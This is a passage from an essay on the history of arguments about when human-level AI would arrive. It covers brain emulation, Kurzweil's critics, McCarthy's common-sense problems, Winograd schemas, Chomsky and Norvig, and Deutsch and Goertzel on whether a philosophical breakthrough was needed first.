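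Emulation also needs a good deal of neuroscience. Researchers must know which properties of a cell matter, how to infer them from images of dead tissue, and what a healthy brain does, so they can tell whether the copy works. For example, biologists published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. More than twenty years later, Sandberg and Bostrom reported that scientists still lacked detailed measurements of the cells' electrical behaviour. A programmer would need these measurements, as well as the map, to know how the connected neurons affect one another.

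Emulation therefore depends on more than engineering effort. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that more money readily buys microscopes and processors, but less readily fills gaps in the understanding of neurons. Emulation would still need far less theory than Yudkowsky demanded, since nobody would have to explain concepts, reasoning or common sense. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was detailed enough, full human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century.

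### Allen and Greaves's objection

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's dates in MIT's *Technology Review* in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out their case as a series of premises. With the reasons they gave, it runs roughly as follows:

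1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science.
4. Such an acceleration is unlikely, because brain science meets a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need.
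5. Duplicating a brain requires much of the same understanding. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not allow anyone to simulate its flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.
6. AI programs built from scratch have remained narrow and brittle.
7. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Kurzweil accepted the first premise, so the dispute was about the others. He complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking, since Allen cited only a 2001 essay. He cited Watson's use of ordinary documents against the sixth premise. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that engineers don't have to reproduce everything biologists find. An engineer building an artificial pancreas, for example, must understand what an islet cell does but doesn't have to simulate the machinery inside each one. He thought the brain was similar, with a limited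 number of designs repeated many times.

Others denied that the software required understanding at all. A day after Allen's article appeared, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This is the basic case for whole brain emulation, but it is too simple. The roundworm at least partly supports the point about the bird, because a scan of its wiring did not show how its cells behave. But Allen and Greaves exaggerated if they meant that copying a brain requires a science of cognition, since knowing how neurons work is a smaller requirement than knowing how people think.

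The complexity brake describes a real difficulty. The Dish quotes Allen and Greaves's remark that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. But progress slows only if the problems grow faster than the tools and the number of researchers, and neither side measured whether they do. The brake was still a serious objection to Kurzweil's timetable, since he had promised a detailed understanding of every brain region by about 2025, which neuroscientists did not come close to achieving.

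The objection has less force against strong AI in general. It concerns explaining a system that evolved, and engineers can avoid that work if they find another way to the same ability, as they did with aircraft. Allen and Greaves dismissed this possibility because the programs of 2011 were narrow, which was true but weak evidence about the next 34 years. The argument is weakest on systems built from scratch, since the large neural networks of the 2020s needed no detailed science of the brain.

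### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil's other reason for thinking the brain was manageable was the small size of the human genome. It contains about three billion letters of DNA at two bits each, which he rounded to 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, so he estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. In August 2010 he put the brain's share, about half, at 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code, fewer than many commercial programs have.

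The biologist PZ Myers replied harshly in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is not a program for the brain. Genes give cells molecular tools and rules for when to use them. The brain forms as billions of cells grow, move and respond to one another, and nobody can deduce this process from the DNA. Biologists could not even reliably predict a protein's folded shape from its gene, which would be only the first step.

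Kurzweil answered that Myers had misread him. The blog post *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010) quotes him as saying that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from the genome. He said he was making "an argument from information theory" to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need "trillions of lines of code". He also said that he had allowed two decades for understanding the brain's basic principles, not one decade, as Myers had reported. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the timescale had never been his point, since Kurzweil gave no reason for any date beyond a vague appeal to exponential growth.

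Kurzweil was right that Myers had attributed to him a method he did not advocate. His point about information is also correct in a limited sense, because an embryo does build a brain with the help of a fairly small amount of inherited information. But the genome works only inside a living cell, and much of the building happens through chemistry without instructions from the DNA. A programmer has to supply or replace what the cell and the chemistry provide, so a million lines is not an estimate of the program's length.

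A short program can be very hard to discover. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, but someone who had only the digits and had never heard of circles would probably not find those lines. The size of the genome is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to understand the brain, which was what Kurzweil and his critics disagreed about. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between the two men in its title, also objected that Kurzweil never quantified how much of the brain scientists already understood.

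The argument also applies only to the brain's initial design. Kurzweil himself estimated that an adult brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome, nearly all of it acquired through experience. The argument therefore supports a more modest claim, that a system that learns a great deal may have a compact design. This is plausible, and it suggests that engineers should look for a way to make a system learn rather than write down what an adult knows, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc.

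### From the cat to the fly

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made the boldest promise about brain simulation in these years. His Blue Brain Project had been modelling a small piece of rat cortex since 2005. The model gave each neuron realistic branches and electrical currents, a degree of detail that corresponds to Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years.

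That November, a group at IBM under Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation with more than a billion neurons and almost nine trillion synapses, somewhat more than a cat's cortex has. Newspapers reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the claim a hoax. He objected that the neurons were single points without branches and that the model was nowhere near as complex as a real animal's brain.

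Markram was right about the cat simulation. Modha's group had matched the number of neurons and synapses but had not copied the wiring of any cat, and the simulation did nothing that a cat does. It also ran far slower than a living brain. It was an impressive demonstration of what computers could handle, but it provided no evidence that a simulation of that size would think. But the same criticism applied to Markram's own plan, because his team filled in most connections from statistical rules rather than from a scan of one brain, so neither project was an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

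Markram's ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain. In 2013 the European Union had chosen to fund his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought simulating the whole brain was premature, and Markram soon lost control of the project. It produced brain atlases and shared computing facilities before ending in 2023. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex, published in 2015, contained about 31,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

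The slower work of mapping real brains has given the copying approach better support. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, a complete map of neurons and their connections, for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation at roughly level 4. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

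Nobody had programmed a theory of feeding into the model, so this is evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that function can emerge from wiring and local rules. However, it covers only a few short, reflex-like behaviours. The model does not learn, and it leaves out most of the chemistry that makes a living fly behave differently when it is hungry or tired.

Copying a mammal's brain is much further off. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, and recordings of many of its neurons responding while the mouse watched videos. Later that year, researchers from Japan and from the brain science institute Paul Allen founded in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They had to assemble the model from data on many animals because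 nobody had scanned an entire mouse brain at the necessary resolution. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the MICrONS sample.

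## What did mainstream researchers think was missing?

Copying a brain would have let engineers build AI without first working out how people think. John McCarthy had worked on that question since the 1950s, mainly by trying to write everyday knowledge in mathematical logic, and he knew better than most where the attempt failed. His description of the unsolved problems is one of the most specific accounts from those years of what AI lacked.

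### McCarthy's unsolved problems

McCarthy thought AI was farthest from human level in common sense. One of his examples was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections and suggested treatments. Within its limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. But it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death, so it was useful only if its users supplied the common sense.

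McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, distinguished a "bounded informatic situation", where the designers decide in advance which facts can matter, from the common-sense situation that people live in. Lecture slides by McCarthy (2004) illustrate the difference with an old puzzle about using a barometer to find the height of a building. The textbook solution is to compare the air pressure at the bottom and the top. But you could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a line and measure the line, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could list beforehand all the facts that might help.

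A related requirement was what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in new information without a person redesigning the program. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If someone adds that one of the missionaries can walk on water, people adjust at once, but a program written for the original puzzle usually needs rewriting. The *Jeopardy!* categories with special rules, which Watson never had to handle, required the same ability. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) had already complained that researchers were redefining AI so that humans did the parts of the task that programs could not.

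Common sense also requires people to withdraw conclusions. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you assume that Tweety can fly, and you drop the assumption when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add another. Since the 1970s, logicians had developed "nonmonotonic" systems that do allow it. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, works in simplified form like this:

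bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) → abnormal(x)

The first line means that any bird that isn't abnormal can fly, and the second that all penguins are abnormal. The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If it is told only that Tweety is a bird, nothing makes Tweety abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Once it is told that Tweety is a penguin, the second line makes Tweety abnormal, and the conclusion no longer follows. McCarthy's full version has several kinds of abnormality, which lets it also conclude that penguins don't fly. But he suspected that simple theories of this kind weren't enough.

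Programs also had difficulty with context. The name "Holmes" refers to a judge in American legal history and to the judge's father, a poet, in American literary history. A program that stored both facts without their contexts would conclude that one man was both. McCarthy wanted programs to treat contexts as things they could reason about, so that they could also work out that the poet was the judge's father. Goertzel's AtomSpace had a similar feature, which could limit a statement to the context of golf, for example. McCarthy said it was too bad that his own approach hadn't become popular.

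The most famous problem on the list is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot carries a cup from the kitchen to the living room. If somebody has written down what carrying does, the robot can infer where the cup now is. But it can't infer that the walls are still white or that the window is still open unless somebody has written that down too. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, this could take up to

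100 × 1,000 = 100,000 statements,

nearly all of which would say that an action leaves something unchanged.

The obvious solution to the frame problem is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In the 1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the simplest form of this rule fails. In their example, someone has a loaded gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. We conclude that Fred dies, but a program that looks for the story with the fewest changes finds two. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains one change, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Logicians later found ways to exclude the second story, and by 2004 McCarthy considered the frame problem largely solved within his formal system, though he was still dissatisfied with how it handled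 simultaneous events.

The frame problem in its original form was technical, and researchers mostly solved it through patient work, which counts in favour of the engineering view. The difficulty in the barometer puzzle remained. A program with good rules for what changes still needs a way to select which of its million facts to consider, and McCarthy had described this problem but not solved it.

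### "More of the same"

In his slides, McCarthy also asked whether "more of the same" would produce human-level AI, listing the next thousandfold increase in computer speed, more Cyc axioms of the same kind, and bigger neural nets. He answered "No." He said he would present new ideas of his own, but that they probably weren't enough either.

Two of the three suggestions are easy to check. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest supercomputer in March 2004, ran at about 36 teraflop/s. China's Tianhe-2 reached almost a thousand times that speed in 2013, but strong AI did not follow. Cyc's staff kept adding axioms for two more decades, also without achieving strong AI. A later section takes up the harder question of whether bigger neural nets were eventually enough.

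His reasons for doubting neural nets applied mostly to the nets of 2004. He pointed out that a program can learn only what it can represent, and that nearly all the learning systems of the time could represent very little. Most of them learned to sort things into categories, which he considered very limited. He expected the biological approach to work eventually if it became more general, and he thought his requirements applied to a neural net as much as to a logical program. He also conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anybody understanding how, so strong AI might be possible without the theory he was looking for.

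The game of Go offers a small test of McCarthy's judgement. He called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and thought the reason was that programmers didn't know how to make a computer divide the board into regions, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact, as human players do. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining a search through possible moves with neural networks that had learned from millions of positions. Its designers had not programmed it to divide up the board. The networks may have learned to do something similar, but McCarthy was wrong if he thought that people had to understand the mechanism before they could build a strong Go program.

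He was more careful about dates. He wrote in his slides that human-level AI might take five years or 500, the same range he had used three decades earlier, in 1972.

The wording and date of McCarthy's best-known remark on the subject are uncertain. In its popular form, strong AI needs 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, and the Einsteins must come first. Markoff (2011), in his *New York Times* obituary of McCarthy, quoted him as asking for "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project" but gave no date or occasion. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the remark to 1978 and gave 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Neither of these versions says that the Einsteins must come first. McCarthy may well have told the joke more than once with different numbers, so it would be unwise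 to rely on any exact wording. In all the versions, he wanted genius as well as money, and money was the smaller part of the problem.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI since the 1960s, when its leaders were making forecasts they later regretted. In a lecture on the field's history, Mitchell (2022) cited both Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would, within twenty years, do any work a man can do and McCarthy's 2006 remark that "AI was harder than we thought." Dreyfus believed that such forecasts rested on a mistake in reasoning. His 2012 article, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying it.

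It is a mistake to assume that the first successful programs lie on a continuous path to strong AI, so that every improvement brings the field closer. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs higher up a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon, which it can never reach by climbing.

Chess supports Dreyfus's case. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes an account of the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue, the classic case of narrow AI, later beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second. McCarthy had hoped that chess would be to AI what the fruit fly is to genetics, a simple case that could teach researchers general principles. He complained that programmers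 had instead concentrated on winning, which he compared to breeding fruit flies for racing.

He also doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term results was leading toward human-level AI, and Minsky agreed with him about the field's priorities. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* describes a mathematics meeting where Minsky lamented the neglect of AI's deepest long-range goals. Some mainstream researchers therefore shared the philosophical critics' suspicion that the field's advances were not bringing it closer to human-level AI.

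Dreyfus's argument is correct as far as it goes, but it is easy to make too much of it. An early success can be evidence without being proof, and Bayes's theorem tells us how much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a certain method leads to strong AI. We then learn that it has mastered chess. If this had a 90% chance of happening when the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance when it is false, the new probability is

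0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

The success has taught us almost nothing, because we should have expected it either way. Now suppose that the same method masters many unrelated tasks with hardly any new work by its designers, and that this had only a 20% chance of happening if the hypothesis is false. The probability rises to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33%

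How much a first step counts as evidence therefore depends on how surprising that step would be if the path led nowhere. Early researchers were right to treat success as evidence, but they mistakenly thought a machine would be very unlikely to master chess without general intelligence.

The comparison with the monkey also assumes what Dreyfus had to prove, that the known methods of AI stop far short of the goal, as trees stop far short of the moon. Nobody knew how far those methods could go. Dreyfus did offer a reason to expect an obstacle, the difficulty of common sense. He thought that people cope with everyday situations through bodily skill and involvement rather than by storing facts and applying rules. This is a serious objection to Cyc, but it has less force against systems that learn without explicit rules, and the fallacy alone gives no reason for pessimism about them.

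Early failure doesn't prove that an approach is blocked, just as early success doesn't prove that it will keep working. McCarthy noted that some people inferred from AI's failure to reach human level so far that it never could. The neural networks that read handwritten digits in 2010 were early relatives of the most general systems of the 2020s. It would have been reasonable not to predict those systems from a record on digits, but wrong to conclude that such networks could not lead to them.

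### Levesque's Winograd schemas

The two sides arguing about common sense needed a test they would both accept. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on logic and knowledge, proposed one. He disliked the Turing test because it rewards a program for fooling people, which it can often do with jokes and evasions. He suggested using multiple-choice questions about pronouns instead, and named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in the early 1970s.

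Levesque's best-known pair is about a trophy:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**. What is too small?

The answer to the first question is the trophy, and the answer to the second is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either object in both sentences. Counting which words usually appear together shouldn't help much either, since the sentences differ by a single word and both objects can be big or small. A person answers by knowing that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. If the trophy doesn't fit, either the trophy is too large or the space is too small, and the last word indicates which.

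Levesque excluded sentences that a program could interpret from word associations alone. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program needs only the association between "pregnant" and women, rather than pills, to work out what "they" refers to. A good schema should be easy for any adult English speaker and hard for a program that relies on such associations. Levesque expected that even full access to a large collection of English text might not help much.

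At first the results supported him. A 2016 competition offered $25,000 for a system that scored about 90%. Guessing gets half the questions right, and the best entry scored only 58% in the first round. Nobody won the prize.

Levesque had tried to rule out the method that succeeded. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google tested language models on the schemas by replacing the pronoun with each possible answer. The model calculated how probable the words were in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" and in the same sentence with "the suitcase is too big". The more probable version counted as its answer. A group of such models scored about 64% on 273 questions. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington further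 trained a larger model on some 40,000 new problems of the same type, which they had paid people to write. It got about 90% of Levesque's questions right, close to the human score.

Supporters of the schemas mostly concluded that the test had failed and that common sense remained unsolved. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 review co-written by Levesque's later collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found some evidence for this caution. When they gave credit only if a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, popular models without special training did no better than chance. People who trained language models drew the opposite lesson, that a network could learn everyday knowledge from text without anyone encoding it by hand.

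The sceptics had a good case in 2019, when a model needed tens of thousands of practice problems, but their case has weakened since. Some models have probably seen the original schemas and their answers online, but anyone can write new pairs, and the large models of the mid-2020s usually answer those correctly too. They must have learned something that functions like the knowledge that large things don't fit into small spaces. Levesque may have been right that the questions require knowledge, but he was wrong to expect that text would help little in acquiring it. The schemas were still much too easy as a test of strong AI, because a system can resolve pronouns well and fail at most paid jobs.

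### Chomsky and Norvig

At a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who used statistics to reproduce language or behaviour without trying to explain it. He said they had some successes, but only if success meant approximating unanalysed data, a definition he considered new in the history of science.

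Chomsky gave an example in an interview with *The Atlantic* the following year. Suppose somebody proposes to replace the physics department with a computer that studies endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. With enough data, the computer might predict what will happen there next better than any physicist could. But it would not give us the laws of motion, and Chomsky thought the purpose of science was to find such laws.

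Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He observed that search engines, speech recognition and machine translation relied on statistical models trained on data. He agreed that engineering success is not the aim of science, but took such success as evidence that a model has captured something real. He also thought Chomsky's view of science was too narrow, because much of science consists of careful description. He considered language a messy product of biology and history, so an accurate account of it might need a very large number of parameters.

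One of Norvig's examples was a claim Chomsky made in 1957. Chomsky compared his invented sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally improbable because neither had occurred in English before, although speakers know that only the first is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this with a simple model trained on newspaper text. The model grouped words by the words they appeared with, so it could estimate the probability of combinations that were not in that text. Under this model, the grammatical order was about 200,000 times more probable than the reverse.

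Pereira's result refuted Chomsky's argument about what statistics can do, but it didn't address his complaint about explanation. The model doesn't show why human languages have the grammars they do or how children learn them from so few examples. Norvig was more convincing about useful systems, while Chomsky was more convincing about the difference between predicting speech and understanding the human ability to speak.

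Because of that difference, their dispute has less to do with building strong AI than it may seem. Chomsky's imaginary machine at the window predicts extremely well, and he objected to it anyway. Someone could agree with him that a large neural network explains nothing about the mind and still expect the network to do most human jobs. The dispute affects the missing-theory view only if people need an explanation before they can build strong AI. Yudkowsky thought they did. McCarthy wanted an explanation at least as much as Chomsky did, but he had allowed that a learning system might succeed without one.

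### How many ideas were missing?

McCarthy suspected that the missing ideas would look simple afterwards. In *AI will be simple*, he imagined a textbook explaining how AI works after it has taken 200 years to achieve. He said the hardest chapter to write would be the one on why nobody had thought of it sooner. An idea simple enough for a first-year course can take generations to find. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole worked out some 150 years later. Boole in turn missed the logic of "all" and "some". So even if only a few ideas are missing, finding them could still take a long time.

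In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research, debated how many insights AI still needed. The debate took place on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, and was mainly about whether a single AI project could improve its own system so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. The answer depended largely on what the improvements would be like. If AI needed a few deep insights, one small team might find the last of them and leap ahead. If it needed thousands of modest improvements, no team could make them all, and the leaders would have to buy, copy or trade for what others had discovered.

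Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, partly because of evidence from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. He thought that was too little time for evolution to add a vast number of complicated new mechanisms. Yet only humans build spacecraft, so a fairly small change in design must have made an enormous difference.

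Hanson drew a different lesson from the same history. He thought the crucial change was that humans could pass on what they learned, so useful discoveries accumulated over thousands of generations. A human who grew up alone would not build a spacecraft either. He also pointed to the economy, where growth comes mostly from many small innovations and seldom from one great idea. On this view, a mind's ability depends more on how much it knows than on an elegant design, which is why Hanson had some sympathy for Cyc. He did not expect such a mind soon, though, because thousands of improvements take a long time, and he thought whole brain emulation might well arrive first.

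Evolution is weak evidence for either Yudkowsky's view or Hanson's. A small genetic change can have large effects because it builds on hundreds of millions of years of improvements in perception, movement and memory, and AI researchers in 2008 had to supply all of those too. Yudkowsky's comparison suggests that the last step may be small once the rest is in place, but it doesn't show how much of the rest researchers already had. Hanson's point about culture explains how human knowledge grew, but not what first gave humans the ability to share it, which could itself be the result of a single important change.

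The state of AI research in 2008 couldn't settle the question either, because the field would have produced narrow and brittle programs whether it lacked only thousands of small improvements or mainly one deep idea. The physicist David Deutsch saw the same narrow programs as Hanson but thought that a single idea would be enough.

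## Was a breakthrough in philosophy needed first?

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, took the missing-theory view further than McCarthy had. In *Creative Blocks*, an October 2012 essay in the online magazine *Aeon*, he argued that the missing idea belonged to philosophy rather than to computer science or brain research. He thought that people trying to program an AGI would not be working on the right problem until someone found that idea.

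### From physics to philosophy

Deutsch had no doubt that AGI was possible. He based this on what he called the universality of computation, a principle he had defended since a 1985 paper on quantum computers. It holds that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in as much detail as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a largely favourable blog post, argues more briefly that if the brain can do it, it seems natural that a machine can too.

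He was equally sure that nobody had begun to write this program. In a shorter version of the essay, posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that the field had made no progress at all in six decades. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one reader objected that programs that reason with probabilities were an important advance. Deutsch would not have counted them as progress, because he believed that an AGI differs in kind from every other program. On that assumption, Watson was no nearer to AGI than a pocket calculator, however well it played. His claim that the field had made no progress therefore depends on his account of intelligence and can't serve as independent evidence for it.

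For Deutsch, what sets an AGI apart is the ability to create new explanations. Programmers normally start from a statement of which outputs a program should give for which inputs. A program that converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit must satisfy

F = 1.8 × C + 32

and anyone can test it by checking that 100 gives 212. Now suppose the program is supposed to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Nobody can list the acceptable outputs in advance. Whoever wrote the list would already have found the explanations, so they would no longer be new.

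But a programmer can also specify a task by writing a test that a solution must pass. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof that nobody has thought of before. One LessWrong reader suggested that a program could generate random hypotheses about dark matter and keep those that fit the observations. Another replied that there are far too many possible hypotheses for this to work. The remaining problem is how to search efficiently, which is hard but not obviously philosophical.

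In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch accepted that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but denied that the search has a fixed objective. People revise their idea of a good explanation as they search, so nobody can write the final test for one at the start.

He also argued from a brain in a vat. If surgeons kept a brain alive but temporarily cut it off from all its senses and muscles, it would have no outputs, yet it would still think and make up explanations, so intelligence can't consist only of a relation between inputs and outputs. Searle's Chinese Room is the reverse case, with perfect outputs and no understanding. The brain-in-a-vat argument is persuasive about what thinking is, but it has less bearing on how to build a thinking machine. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for what they did, and their private thinking came with it, so engineers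 might likewise get thought by selecting for its visible effects.

### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch took his account of explanation from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper held that people learn by guessing at solutions to problems and looking for faults in the guesses by argument and experiment. They discard or repair the guesses that fail. Those that survive are still guesses, which a later test may overturn. Popper denied that anybody learns by induction, which means observing a regularity often enough and then concluding that it holds in general, though many people suppose that scientists work this way. Evidence doesn't supply a general theory in the first place, and it can refute the theory but cannot establish it. For example, a single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove.

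Someone who has recorded temperatures in London for years can predict a warm July without knowing why it is warm. One conjecture is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, so each half of the planet leans towards the sun for part of the year. This also explains why summer days are long and why July isn't warm in Sydney. It is a better conjecture than the Earth being closer to the sun in July, which would make Sydney warm then too. The tilt appears nowhere in the temperature records, so somebody had to think of it.

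Deutsch used the calendar as an example. Over thousands of days he had always seen the year begin with 19, yet he was not surprised when it began with 20. If he had assumed that the future resembles the past, he would have expected 19 again.

Several LessWrong readers thought this unfair to statistical methods. A program given only dates from the 1990s would keep predicting 19, but one given a whole century of dates could work out how the digits change. People also learn about calendars from much other experience. These readers were right about the example, but Deutsch's deeper objection was about where hypotheses come from. A householder whose alarm has gone off can use Bayes's theorem to divide belief between a burglary and a false alarm, but the theorem won't give them the idea of an earthquake. As Deutsch put it in 2019, Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them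 but cannot generate new ones.

He concluded that without Popper's theory, researchers could not begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do. He admitted that the theory was only a start. Popper described what conjecture and criticism achieve, but not the steps by which a mind arrives at a good guess. A programmer would need those steps.

Even if Deutsch was right about explanation, it doesn't follow that the theory must come first. His own principle of universality allows a computer to copy a brain in full detail, and the copy would create explanations even if nobody understood how. Evolution also produced human minds without a theory. In 2019 Deutsch considered evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs. He objected that nobody knew how to do this without causing vast suffering, or how to prevent the creatures from developing a culture that stifled new ideas. These are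 good reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it would fail. At most, he showed that people need a theory to write an AGI deliberately.

### A single idea in the genes

Deutsch agreed with the optimists that a single idea might be all that was missing, though he thought it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He reasoned that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for this ability must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

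In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the two genomes. At two bits a letter, these come to

35,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 9 million bytes

or a little over 1% of the genome. (This leaves out the positions of the changes, and some five million places where one species has gained or lost DNA.) Most of the differences probably have no effect, and about half arose on the chimpanzee's side, so the part that matters for the mind must be much smaller. But even a tenth of nine million bytes has room for a great many ideas. The calculation puts a limit on the amount of information, and one great idea or ten thousand small adjustments would both fit within it.

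A LessWrong reader identified a more serious problem, which also affects Yudkowsky's comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. A machine that had whatever separates us from chimpanzees would still fall short of strong AI if it lacked the abilities we share with them. Deutsch thought that apes copy behaviour without understanding it and that ordinary programming could reproduce this, so he could reply that the shared abilities are the easy part. But no robot of 2012 could climb, forage and find its way about as a chimpanzee does, so nobody had shown this.

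Other readers suggested that some of the information might come from the womb or from culture. Culture is the more serious possibility, and Deutsch's later account of prehistory strengthens it. He argued in 2019 that early humans could already create explanations but used this ability almost entirely to work out what their elders were doing, so hundreds of thousands of years passed with hardly any innovation. If he is right, a program could contain the great idea and still achieve little until someone had brought it up well.

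### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel answered the same month with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He admired Deutsch's physics but thought following his advice would dramatically slow AGI research. He attributed the delay to three causes, none of them related to Popper.

Computers were still weak compared with the brain, and those of earlier decades had been far weaker, so sixty years of failure were to be expected even if researchers had had the right ideas. Companies and governments also spent very little on general intelligence, funding narrow AI such as Watson or Google's self-driving cars instead. Finally, there was what Goertzel called the integration bottleneck. A general intelligence needs many complicated components, and the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on each of them, so good parts don't automatically make a good system. Goertzel had designed CogPrime to overcome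 this.

He also denied that builders need a theory of what they are building. A painter can paint a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty, so perhaps programmers can build a mind that explains things without having a theory of explanation. But a painter can see whether the picture is improving and change it until it looks right. Programmers can work this way only if they can recognise improvement in a half-finished mind, which Goertzel admitted was hard to do with OpenCog.

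Goertzel's point about prediction is stronger. Deutsch had written that prediction is only a tiny part of thinking, and Goertzel replied that explanations may matter because they improve predictions. Someone who knows that the Earth's axis is tilted can predict the seasons in a country without any records from there. A system that must predict well in unfamiliar situations might have to form explanations, so researchers could get to explanation by working on prediction. Deutsch could object that people also want explanations when they have nothing to predict, such as why there are infinitely many prime numbers. But Goertzel only had to show how the ability to explain might arise, and even if it arose for prediction, it could also be used for other things.

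Hardware has held up best of Goertzel's three causes, since the language models of the 2020s needed far more computing power than any AI researcher had in 2012. The integration bottleneck has held up less well, because a single large network took over much of the work for which he had planned separate components.

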